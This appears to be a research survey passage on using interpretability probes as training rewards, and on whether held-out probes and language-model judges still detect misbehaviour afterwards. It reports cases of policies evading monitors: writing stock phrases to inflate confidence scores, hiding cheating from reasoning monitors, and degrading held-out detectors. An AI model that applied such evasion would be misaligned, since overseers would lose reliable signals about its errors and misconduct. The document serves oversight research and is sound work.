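The first variant multiplies the checker's verdict by the probe's score $s$, so a wrong answer can earn at most 0.1, however high its score. Adding them would be much less safe, because a wrong answer with a score of 0.99 would earn more than 1, as much as a right answer with a low score. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends the same kind of fix for other bonuses, giving them only for correct answers. When those bonuses were added to the outcome reward, the total kept rising as accuracy fell.

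Multiplication protects accuracy, but it does not reward calibration. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, and is at least in a form the checker can parse, the expected reward is

$$s\,[\,p + 0.1(1-p)\,] = s\,(0.1 + 0.9p)$$

For every $p$, this is highest at $s = 1$, as with the rewards for certainty above. So the policy could learn to solve more problems and still put the stock phrases in every rollout, which would leave the probe overconfident on the mistakes. Yeung and Ramaswamy don't report phrase counts or the probe's calibration for this policy, so it is unclear whether this happened.

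In the second variant, the policy generates eight rollouts per problem, and the update uses only the four with the highest probe scores. The checker still supplies the reward. This should discourage text exploits, because a wrong answer that gets a high probe score enters the update and receives a lower reward than any right answers there. A wrong answer with a low probe score is left out, so the update doesn't directly penalize it.

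Yeung and Ramaswamy say the resulting policy commits early and gets the answer right. The drop to 0.91 answers per rollout is harder to interpret than their description suggests, because an average below one means that at least 9% of rollouts contained no answer. Also, if training rollouts always stopped after one answer, the policy can't have directly learned to avoid writing a second.

A larger experiment supports using a probe to filter rollouts, although its probes detect padding rather than correctness. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) trained probes to recognise padding, which is reasoning that continues after the model could already have given the right answer. The probes used frozen reading throughout training. Any rollout whose padding score was too high got no reward and no weight in the update, and the checker graded the rest.

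On programming problems, the share of responses flagged by the probe fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. A new probe fitted to the trained policy's activations found a similar drop, from 29.0% to 6.9%. GPT-4.1, which judged the reasoning without seeing the probe's scores, rated 73% of responses free of padding, up from 49%. These checks make it much less likely that the policy merely learned to write text that fools the probe or changed its representations to evade it. Yeung and Ramaswamy's variants had no comparable checks. The filter may have reduced accuracy, which was 18.3% at the end of training, compared with 21.4% without the filter. But with 131 test problems and one run each, that difference could be noise.

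Yeung and Ramaswamy propose a third use of the probe, as a baseline, but they did not test it. RLOO normally subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts on the same problem. They would subtract the average probe score of those rollouts instead:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the checker's reward for rollout $i$, and $G$ is the number of rollouts. The probe scores come only from other rollouts, so a rollout can't improve its own result by exploiting the probe's errors, and on average the update points the same way as before. A bad probe could still make learning noisier. If it read 0.99 on a problem the policy gets right 32% of the time, right answers would be weighted by only +0.01 and wrong ones by −0.99, where the usual baseline would give about +0.68 and −0.32. Even a good probe might add little, because the other rollouts' rewards already give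 a reasonable estimate of how often the policy is right.

All three designs need an answer checker to supply the reward, although Yeung and Ramaswamy argue that the designs matter most for tasks without one, where a probe may be the only signal available. For those tasks, their experiments support only one use of the probe, which is choosing among answers after training.

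## Experiments with probes kept out of training

Yeung and Ramaswamy did not test their final policies with a held-out probe, so it is unclear whether one would have revealed the collapse. Developers who reward one probe might hope that another, fitted before training and never rewarded, stays reliable. Experiments have tested this for toxicity and cheating on programming tasks, but not for confidence. Held-out toxicity probes mostly kept working. On the programming tasks, training against one detector sometimes ruined others that were not used in the reward.

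### Preference training with toxicity probes

In October 2025, Wehner and Fritz compared reward, held-out and retrained probes on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. They asked it to respond to toxic comments from an online discussion dataset. A separate text classifier labeled about 23% of its replies as toxic.

Each probe was a logistic regression on the layer-20 activations, averaged over the reply, and was fitted to 500 replies that the text classifier had labelled. Two held-out probes were fitted to different replies and were not used to train the language model. Two retrained probes were fitted to the trained model's activations.

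The held-out probes differed considerably from the reward probe. When Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes to different samples, the average cosine similarity between their weights was only 0.25. But all the probes read the same layer and were trained on the same classifier's labels, so they could still make the same mistakes.

The first training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses. The untrained model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and the reward probe scored them. The reply with the lowest toxicity score became the preferred one, $y^+$, and the reply with the highest became the rejected one, $y^-$. Training then minimized

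$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $x$ is the comment, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the untrained model and $\beta$ a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred reply more likely, relative to the untrained model, and the rejected reply less likely. The probe's score only decides which reply is which, before training begins, so, as with frozen reading, the model gains nothing by changing its activations.

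For comparison, Wehner and Fritz also ranked the replies using the text classifier and no probe. The last three columns show AUROC after training.

| Ranking by | Toxic replies | Reward probe | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The held-out probes did worst in the run that used no probe in training, although one would expect training on a probe's scores to harm them most. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on probe rankings encourages the model to keep the features that probes read, because it has to distinguish high-scoring replies from low-scoring ones.

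One might doubt that this explains much, because the probes learned from the text classifier's labels. A model trained on the classifier's rankings also has to tell toxic replies from harmless ones, so it should have much the same reason to keep those features.

The gap may be noise. Wehner and Fritz ran each setting with one seed and warn that the results are noisy. They don't state how many replies they used to calculate the AUROCs. If they used the same 100 test comments as for the toxicity rates, the classifier run produced only 11 toxic replies, and its AUROC of 0.866 has a standard error of about 0.07. It would then differ from the one-probe run's AUROC by less than one standard error, and from the ten-probe run's by less than two.

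The retrained probes' score of 0.770 is poor evidence that training removed information about toxicity from the activations. The held-out probes scored 0.866 on the same model, so a linear probe at least that good exists, and training a new probe on enough data should find it. The retrained probes may have had too little data. If each was again trained on 500 replies, only about 55 of those would have been toxic in the classifier run, compared with about 115 before training.

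### Fine-tuning with gradients through the probe

In their second method, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments, which makes it more toxic, and added the probe's toxicity score to the loss to counteract this:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,p(h)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, $p(h)$ is the probe's score and $\lambda$ weights the penalty. The probe stayed fixed, but gradients passed through it.

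| Penalty | Toxic replies | Reward probe | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

With one probe in the loss, that probe's AUROC was 0.03 lower than without the penalty. The held-out probes' AUROC was 0.01 lower, and the retrained probes' was slightly higher. One would expect this pattern if the model had partly evaded the reward probe, but the differences are tiny. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered the scores while mostly preserving their ranking, in which case a lower cutoff would restore much of the lost accuracy.

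The test also put little pressure on the probes, since the penalty prevented only about three toxic replies in 100. In a separate comparison with ten probes, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to as much as 1,000 had no consistent effect on toxicity. Wehner and Fritz don't report AUROCs for the heavier penalties. Those AUROCs would have shown more about how well the held-out probes work under stronger pressure.

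*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a stronger test, in which the models evaded a fixed harmfulness probe and stayed harmful. The probe's scores for harmful and harmless responses fell together, so the harmful responses crossed the cutoff but the two groups stayed separate. A retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.88 on Mistral-7B and 0.90 on Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

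That study had no held-out probe, but one might have kept working at its old cutoff for longer than the reward probe did. The activations moved mainly along the reward probe's weights. If a held-out probe of the same scale has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the reward probe, as in the toxicity study, its score moves only a quarter as far. The smaller shift wouldn't help if training also mixed the two groups together, as it apparently did in Fel and colleagues' runs with gradients, where the reward probe's AUROC fell to about 0.6.

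### Shifted scores and lost discrimination

A detector can fail because its scores shift or because it loses the ability to separate the two groups. The measure $d'$ ("d-prime") isolates the second problem. It is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, in units of the spread within each group. For cheating and honest answers with equal spread $\sigma$,

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{cheat}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}}{\sigma}$$

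If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, $d'$ is AUROC on another scale. A $d'$ of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5, a $d'$ of 1 to 0.76 and a $d'$ of 2 to 0.92.

Take an invented detector that flags any answer with a suspicion score above 0.6, with a spread of 0.2 in each group.

| | Average, cheating | Average, honest | $d'$ | Cheating answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
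| Before training | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 84% | 16% |
| Both groups shift down | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 31% | 1% |
| Honest answers score higher | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 84% | 84% |

After the downward shift, the detector misses most of the cheating, but lowering the cutoff to 0.3 restores its original performance. In the last row, no cutoff helps, and a developer who tracked only the scores of cheating answers wouldn't notice the problem because those scores haven't changed.

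### Spillover between probes and language-model judges

In July 2026, researchers used $d'$ to test whether training against one detector damages others. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems that it could pass by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. The model earned a reward for passing the test and lost some of it when one detector flagged the response as suspicious. The researchers kept the other detectors out of training.

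The six detectors were four language-model judges and two linear probes. The judges used two models, a weaker one with an AUROC of about 0.9 before training and a stronger one at 0.99. Each model read either the final output alone or the reasoning as well. One probe was trained on honest and cheating solutions to the same set of problems, and the other was a more general deception probe.

The probes used frozen reading, so any damage to them came from changes in the policy's text.

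Most detectors became somewhat worse at separating cheating from honest code even in control runs with no penalty, probably because the policy cheated more often and its responses changed. The researchers subtracted this loss before comparing detectors. After the subtraction, training against a probe lowered the $d'$ of all the judges, possibly by more than it lowered the other probe's. Training against the weaker judges also lowered the $d'$ of the probes, even though judges and probes are very different kinds of detector. Training against the stronger judges made most other detectors better at separating cheating from honest code.

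Shifts in scores spread between detectors more consistently than losses in the ability to distinguish cheating from honest code. When the detector in the reward scored the policy's cheating as less suspicious, the held-out detectors tended to do so too, but they could often still rank cheating above honest code. Those detectors needed a new cutoff, and finding one requires reliably labelled answers.

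The damage was much worse in one run, where the penalty came from the weaker judge with access to the reasoning. The $d'$ of the stronger judge with the same access fell from 3.75 to 1.25, which corresponds to a fall in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.81. This happened because the stronger judge rated honest answers as more suspicious, as in the last row of the invented example, and not because it became more lenient towards cheating. Both probes ended with a $d'$ of about zero because they rated honest and cheating answers as equally suspicious.

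These results are preliminary because they come from a few dozen runs with one model on one task, and the error bars are wide. The averages for damage include only runs in which more than 10% of responses cheated at some point, so they show what happens to other detectors when a penalty fails to keep cheating rare, not how often that happens. I would put more weight on the existence of spillover than on any comparison between two detectors, and the researchers' caveats support this.

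Wong and colleagues' results support this, since three judges they kept out of training lost about a third of their accuracy. In an earlier benchmark of penalties on similar programming tasks, the accuracy of the detector in use fell by about 16 points in runs that ended in cheating but changed little in honest runs. However, this benchmark had no held-out probes and too few runs to tell whether the detectors' decline allowed the cheating or the cheating changed what they had to detect.

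### What carries over to confidence

A shift in a confidence probe's scores is a calibration error, even if the AUROC stays the same. Correcting it requires fitting a new mapping from scores to probabilities on newly graded answers from the trained model, whereas a cheating detector needs only a new cutoff after a shift.

The logic experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov is the closest case, because their held-out probe measured whether a statement was derivable. The probe's scores shifted when the model learned to bluff, so if used as a confidence estimate, it would have become overconfident about many of the statements the model was bluffing about. They also cite a study in which supervised fine-tuning made a model worse at admitting ignorance, while probes fitted before the fine-tuning could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

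A held-out probe can also become outdated when the reward includes no detector. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks and probed for associations stated in the prompt. The accuracy of a probe fitted before training fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. A similar drop in a confidence probe's accuracy after training on a probe reward would not by itself show that the reward caused the drop.

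A probe's stability may also depend on which tokens it reads. The toxicity probes averaged activations over a whole reply, whereas many correctness probes read a single token just before or after the answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, using probes that detect who wrote a text. Probes fitted before post-training still worked well afterward on the tokens of the text, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. In four of six model families, even probes fitted to the post-trained model extracted less at that position than probes had before post-training, on at least one set of texts. These probes detected authorship rather than confidence, but the results are a reason to expect a held-out confidence probe to be less stable than the toxicity results suggest.

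The biggest difference is that toxicity probes predict a property of the reply itself, while correctness probes predict something that depends on the world. A model that processes a reply usually has the information needed to detect toxicity, but it may have no sign that an answer is wrong. Training can therefore lower a correctness probe's AUROC without damaging the probe.

A probe's AUROC can fall when a model improves, even if its readings on the remaining errors stay the same, because those errors can be harder to detect. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. A probe gives a low reading to 30 of the 40 wrong answers and the same high reading to all the other answers, so its AUROC is 0.875. Training then teaches the model to correct 20 of the 30 errors that the probe could detect, and the probe gives the corrected answers that same high reading. The probe detects only ten of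 the 20 remaining errors, and its AUROC falls to 0.75.

### How to read the three kinds of probe together

Developers learn the most from reward, held-out and retrained probes when they test them all on the same newly graded answers from the trained policy and measure both AUROC and calibration error. RLFR's transfer test compared the same reward probes on two models, so it could not distinguish between the cases below.

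The old probes also need to be scored before training, on the same kind of examples used to test them afterwards. In one experiment, two probes for hallucination and weak reasoning ranked training pairs for Qwen3.6-27B. Their AUROCs on a test set were about 0.50 and 0.34 after training and about the same before it, so the probes had never worked on that test set. Without the earlier scores, the later ones could look like evidence that the model had learned to evade the probes. A new probe's AUROC rose from 0.47 to 0.53 during training, which is too close to chance to show much.

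If the reward probe fails but the held-out probe still works, the policy has probably learned something specific to the reward probe, such as wording that raises only that probe's score or a change in the activations along its direction. The activations clearly still contain the information, and the held-out probe can still provide a confidence estimate. This result is more reassuring the more the two probes differ. A held-out probe at another layer, trained on other data, is a better check than one that differs only in its training sample. None of the experiments above shows this pattern clearly. Wong and colleagues come closest, since the drift they measured was strongest at the reward probe's layer and absent at a much earlier one, where a held-out probe would presumably still have worked.

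If both old probes fail but a retrained one works, the information is still there, but the old probes no longer fit the model or the text it writes. Running the new text through the original model would show whether the model or the text caused the failure. Yeung and Ramaswamy's study did not include this comparison. In the experiments with Qwen3-8B, the text caused it. A matched run without the probe reward would then show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

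A retrained probe can work well even if the original internal signal is gone. For example, the policy may have started writing a stock phrase whenever it is unsure, and the new probe may have learned to detect that phrase. Such a probe would still be useful for estimating this policy's confidence. Comparing the directions of the old and new probes doesn't show whether the signal survived, because Wehner and Fritz's ten probes already differed greatly in direction although they all read the same untrained model.

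When all three fail, training has not necessarily erased the internal signal. The retrained probe may have had too few wrong answers to learn from, or the information may have moved to another layer or into a form that a linear probe can't read. The remaining errors may also be ones that never had an internal signal, as in the example with 100 questions.

Developers can help separate these explanations by running a fixed set of graded answers from the original model through the trained model and fitting a new probe to the resulting activations. If the new probe works, the trained model still represents correctness, and probes probably fail on its own answers because training changed the kinds of answers and errors it produces. If the new probe also fails, even with plenty of data, other layers and a nonlinear design, the trained model has probably lost information that the original had. If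 so, no probe could supply a useful internal confidence, and developers would have to rely on checking the answers directly.

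## Proposals to keep some probes out of training

Checking answers directly is slow and expensive, and impossible on some tasks, so developers have good reason to keep a probe out of the model's training. In 2025 and 2026, researchers debated how much of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to keep out of training. Most focused on deception and cheating, but much of the argument also applies to confidence.

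### The case for an untouched test

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, proposes the strictest rule. Developers may train on a model's final output, but never on how the model reached it or on the tools that reveal this. Developers need those tools to detect misbehaviour, and training on them teaches the model to evade them. His main evidence is an OpenAI experiment that penalised a model for thinking about cheating in its written reasoning. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A model can change its written reasoning just by choosing other words, so the experiment is better evidence that a model will learn to evade checks on its text than that it will change its internal representations to evade a probe.

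*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes a comment by Bronson Schoen that is probably the best argument for the rule. Developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning and then its activations. If they train on the activations too and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have improved or may only have learned to disguise its activations, and the developers have nothing left to check that would show which.

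Nanda disagrees in the February 2026 post mentioned earlier. He points out that all alignment training rewards some stand-in for good behaviour, and sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid it on activations. Some goals may also be easier to specify through activations, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not just because someone is watching. He also doubts that the test the critics want to protect is very useful yet, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. That last point is weaker for confidence, since Xi and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.948 on trivia, and developers would lose something useful if training made a probe like that unreliable.

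In reply to Schoen, Nanda adds that "internals" covers many techniques, so nonlinear probes might still work if linear ones fail, and other tools might work even if all probes fail. Schoen still worries that companies will adopt a useful method unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehaviour. Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily run that experiment, but that they would also have to show that the damaged tool mattered.

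Nanda separates use in frontier models from research, and says he doesn't know whether such use would do more good than harm. He expected the engineering to delay it anyway. Commenters doubted this because a probe reward needs only one extra pass through the model, and one estimated that the work would take a few days. Nanda conceded that this version would be easier than he had suggested. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Goodfire announced a private test version of a training platform, Silico, and a reproduction of RLFR on it. Engineering difficulty is therefore a weak safeguard, at least for developers outside the largest companies.

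### Frozen probes and refitted ones

Nanda worries more about refitting a probe every 100 steps or so than about keeping it fixed. A model trained against a fixed probe only has to evade that one, so a new probe fitted afterwards would probably work. If the probe keeps being refitted, the model can evade it for good only by using a representation that no probe of that kind can read. He also expects refitting to make the training more effective, which would make refitting tempting.

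One commenter replied that if a model has so far moved a property from one linear direction to another, it will probably keep doing so. Each refit would then carry no more risk than training with the original probe. Nanda answered that refitting puts much more pressure on the model to make the property impossible to probe at all.

The limited evidence favours the commenter. When researchers updated a harmfulness probe after every training step, a fresh probe could still detect harmfulness after training. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, Taufeeque and colleagues found that retraining probes periodically made little difference to how often policies ended up honest. But the first result comes from models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the second concerns behaviour, not whether a probe could still read the activations.

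Applying the probe to a frozen model should remove most of this worry, because the policy then gets no reward for changing how it encodes correctness, however often the developers refit the probe. Refitting then mainly helps stop the policy from exploiting the probe through the text it writes, as it finds new ways to do so.

### Separating beliefs from desires

Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), agrees with Mowshowitz about language models. He thinks rewarding them through a probe in the straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea. He defends it only for a different kind of system, modelled on the brain, in which beliefs and desires are in separate parts that learn from different signals.

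In a simplified version, a plan produces a list of belief activations $b$, and the system's desire for the plan is

$$V = w \cdot b$$

Prediction errors change the part that produces $b$, and reward changes only the weights $w$. A probe can therefore read $b$ and feed its reading into the reward without the reward changing the part that produces $b$. In Byrnes's words, "the loop doesn't close". His example is compassion, in which people react to the belief that a friend is suffering even when the friend is far away.

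This is close to the goal of a calibration reward, which should change what the model reports without changing its internal estimate. But in an ordinary language model, the same weights produce both. One commenter suggested gradient routing, which confines certain updates to certain weights, but it isn't clear that a model has weights that encode desires but no beliefs.

Frozen reading approximates the separation because the reward can't change the copy of the model that the probe reads. But the copy also stops learning, so the probe may give a correct answer a low score if the answer depends on a fact the policy learned later.

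On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction that also applies here. If the system happens to try a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the probe, the reward will make that plan more common. A plan that only partly avoids the probe can earn partial reward, so the system can learn to avoid it in stages. The separation therefore protects against representation changes but not against text exploits, such as the one Yeung and Ramaswamy's policy apparently learned in run B.

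Another argument, made in July 2026, depends less on the system's design and more on how evading the probe would harm the model. On this view, training on a probe is reasonably safe if disguising the probed feature would damage the model's own thinking, and if the feature is harder to change than the misbehaviour. A tendency to resist shutdown that helps the model reach its other goals would be hard to train away, so the model would probably learn to evade a linear probe before it lost the tendency.

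For confidence, the answer depends partly on whether the model uses the signal that the probe detects. If the signal is a by-product, the model can disguise it without performing worse. If the model relies on the signal to decide when to abstain, erasing it would make the model worse at abstaining. But the model can instead re-encode the signal, as in the earlier rotation example, so that the old probe fails while the model uses the information exactly as before. A developer would need evidence that such re-encoding is hard to learn, and there is hardly any for correctness probes.

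### Training with some tools and testing with others

Thomas McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, wants to use interpretability to guide training and accepts that doing so could make it unreliable for testing models. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), he suggests using one set of techniques for training and another for testing.

This division is natural because training tools run constantly and must use little compute, while a thorough test happens once, before release, and can use much slower tools. For training, he suggests tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. For the test, his examples include activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations, and AI agents that investigate a model at length.

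McGrath himself raises the objection that the two sets may fail together. The most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how independent they can be. He is more hopeful about activation oracles because they can, in principle, read more complicated encodings. He calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before being used in a frontier training run.

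A commenter in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) makes a related objection to Goodfire's broader plan to split each training update into interpretable parts and keep only the wanted ones. They argue that the training pressure would move into whatever parts nobody understands. Separate testing tools address this objection only if they can read those parts.

Confidence poses a further problem that better tools can't solve. If a policy learns to write "I checked this against the source", the sentence might raise the model's internal confidence as well as the probe's score. Even a perfect probe would then correctly measure high confidence, so finding the error would require checking the answer itself.

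### What "held out" can mean for a confidence probe

A developer can make a reserved probe differ from the reward probe in at least five ways.

| Difference | What it helps against | What the two probes may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | Chance patterns in one set of answers | The grader's mistakes |
| Layer | A representation change confined to one layer | Wording that affects every layer |
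| Token position | Activations that look good at one token only | Wording that comes before both tokens |
| Probe type | Encodings that one kind of formula misreads | The same activations and labels |
| Label source | Mistakes made by one grader | Mistakes that both graders make |

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* proposes validation probes trained on different data and at different layers, and new probes fitted after training. McGrath asks for different kinds of tool. Nanda says nonlinear probes, activation oracles and probes for other concepts might still work after training.

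In each case, independence is mostly an assumption. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* acknowledges this and describes two ways measures can be related. They may get worse together when training targets one of them, or they may have the same blind spots from the start. The paper's version of the rule, taken from Daniel Kokotajlo, is that developers should keep some test in reserve and not train on it or on anything remotely similar. Even a different kind of detector may not meet that standard, since training against some language-model judges also weakened linear probes.

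Token position and label source get much less attention in these proposals, but they may matter more than the layer for confidence. Yeung and Ramaswamy's reward probe read the token just before the answer, so its score couldn't reflect whether the equation that followed was right. A second probe at the same token would have had the same limitation, even at another layer. The score of a probe at the end of the answer could at least have depended on the equation.

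The source of the labels matters because probes learn their grader's errors. Suppose a grader tends to accept vague answers, and a developer uses its verdicts to train both a reward probe and a reserved probe. Even if the reserved probe is trained on different questions and at a different layer, both probes' scores will rise as the policy becomes vaguer, and the reserved probe will seem to confirm the reward probe's scores. A few hundred human labels, or an exact answer key, would expose the problem.

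Keeping a probe in reserve also takes some discipline. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can easily put training pressure on properties they meant to hold out. This could happen to a reserved confidence probe if someone used it to filter a fine-tuning dataset, or if its test questions ended up in the training data.

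*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes evaluating the version of the model saved before any training on interpretability, and trusting the trained version no more than the saved one. The saved version is worth keeping frozen to process the new policy's text, but it is less useful as a substitute for testing the new model. A calibration reward is supposed to change the model's confidence, so users can't judge the new model's calibration from the old model's calibration error.

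### When to consult the reserved probe

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (Matt MacDermott, 2025) uses a simple calculation to show why it matters how developers use a test. Suppose that only 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Suppose also that a tiny change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass.

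If the developers penalise failure during training, every model learns to pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned probably stays near 10%. If they save the test for the end, discard any model that fails and start again with another method, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 1$$

so half of the passing models are aligned. The same arithmetic works with "well calibrated" in place of "aligned".

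If developers keep the test out of training, only 18% of models pass, so they would need five or six full training runs on average to get one that does. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that training methods have a lot in common, so each failure is evidence that the next attempt will fail too. It adds that training on the test can also make good models more common. If training on the test raised the share of good models from 10% to 60%, then 60% of passing models would be good even if every model passed, compared with 50% when the test is held out.

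Waiting until the end to test is also wasteful when something goes wrong early. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's run A, most of the loss of accuracy came after update 40, when the probe's score was already rising, so a check at that point could have prevented most of it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* gives another reason to test early: a weaker model is less able to fool the test.

But each time developers act on a check, they select for models that pass it. Mowshowitz argues that any use of a monitor's findings adds some of this selection pressure, even without a reward. He quotes OpenAI's concern that fixing only the cheats a monitor catches could favour those it misses, although OpenAI had found no evidence of this. The pressure is presumably far weaker than in training, since choosing among 20 saved versions of a model is a single decision, whereas RLFR made 32,768 attempts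 in every update. MacDermott also accepts that developers can overfit to a validation test, but says this is much less of a problem in practice than training on it.

Developers who keep the version with the highest average score from the reserved probe favour versions that it scores too highly. A version with many confident errors gains no advantage if they instead choose the one on which the probe best separates answers graded right from those graded wrong. They may still pick a version that did well by chance. With a standard error of 0.022, the best of 20 equally good versions will on average appear about 0.04 better than it is, if each is tested on separate answers. Testing the chosen version again on new answers removes that overestimate.

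A reasonable compromise would be to use one probe for regular checks and leave another unread until the end. The developers should decide beforehand what result would make them stop or discard the run. If they change the reward after seeing the final result and train again, the second probe has become a regular check, and they need a new probe for the final test.

### How many graded answers a check needs

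Even a well-chosen reserved probe can miss decay if the test is small. For a probe with an AUROC of $A$, tested on $n_r$ right and $n_w$ wrong answers, a standard approximation to the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_r-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_w-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_r\,n_w}}$$

where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers and an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error is about 0.022.

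Now suppose that after training, on a new sample of the same size, the AUROC is 0.75. Its standard error is about 0.024, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.022^2 + 0.024^2} \approx 0.033$$

The fall of 0.05 is only 1.5 standard errors. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 0.01 to a fall of 0.11, so the probe may be unharmed or much worse. If its true AUROC had fallen by 0.05, a test of this size would detect that only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 680 right and 680 wrong answers in each sample. For a model that is right 90% of the time, that means grading about 6,800 answers before training and another 6,800 after.

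Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. With 20 independent checks at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

Developers can measure a change in AUROC much more precisely with a small sample by running the same graded answers through the old and new models. The errors in the two AUROCs then tend to be in the same direction. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference drops from 0.033 to about 0.015, which is small enough to distinguish a fall of 0.05 from noise. This comparison can detect representation changes but not text exploits, because the text is fixed. Developers need new answers from the trained policy to find those exploits.

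A shift in the scores is easier to detect than a loss of ranking ability. With 400 answers and a Brier score of 0.2, the gap between average confidence and accuracy has a standard error of about 0.022, so a gap of 10 percentage points would be easy to detect. This gap should be the first thing to check in a probe meant to report confidence.

### What an answer key adds

Confidence is easier to check than deception, because on many tasks developers can find out whether an answer is right without using a probe. Deception is much harder to label because, as *Misalignment classifiers* points out, a wrong answer may be deceptive or just mistaken, and which it is depends on the model as well as the text.

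Schoen's argument is therefore weaker for correctness probes, because developers can still check these probes against graded answers. If training ruins both the reward probe and the reserved one, developers will be able to detect the failure, then use the graded answers to fit a replacement or to check the model's stated confidence directly.

The advantage is greatest on tasks with an answer key, but there developers can reward calibration without a probe, as RLCR does. On tasks without a key, they have to assume that a probe tested on gradable questions still works, and Xi and colleagues' probe lost its calibration when they moved it from trivia to mathematics. Developers could still grade a small random sample of answers by hand and keep those answers out of training. A few hundred would be enough to detect a large shift in the scores, but not a modest fall in AUROC.

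An answer key can also test only factual calibration. Developers still need a reliable internal measure to test faithful calibration, and the critics' argument for keeping such a measure out of training applies almost unchanged.
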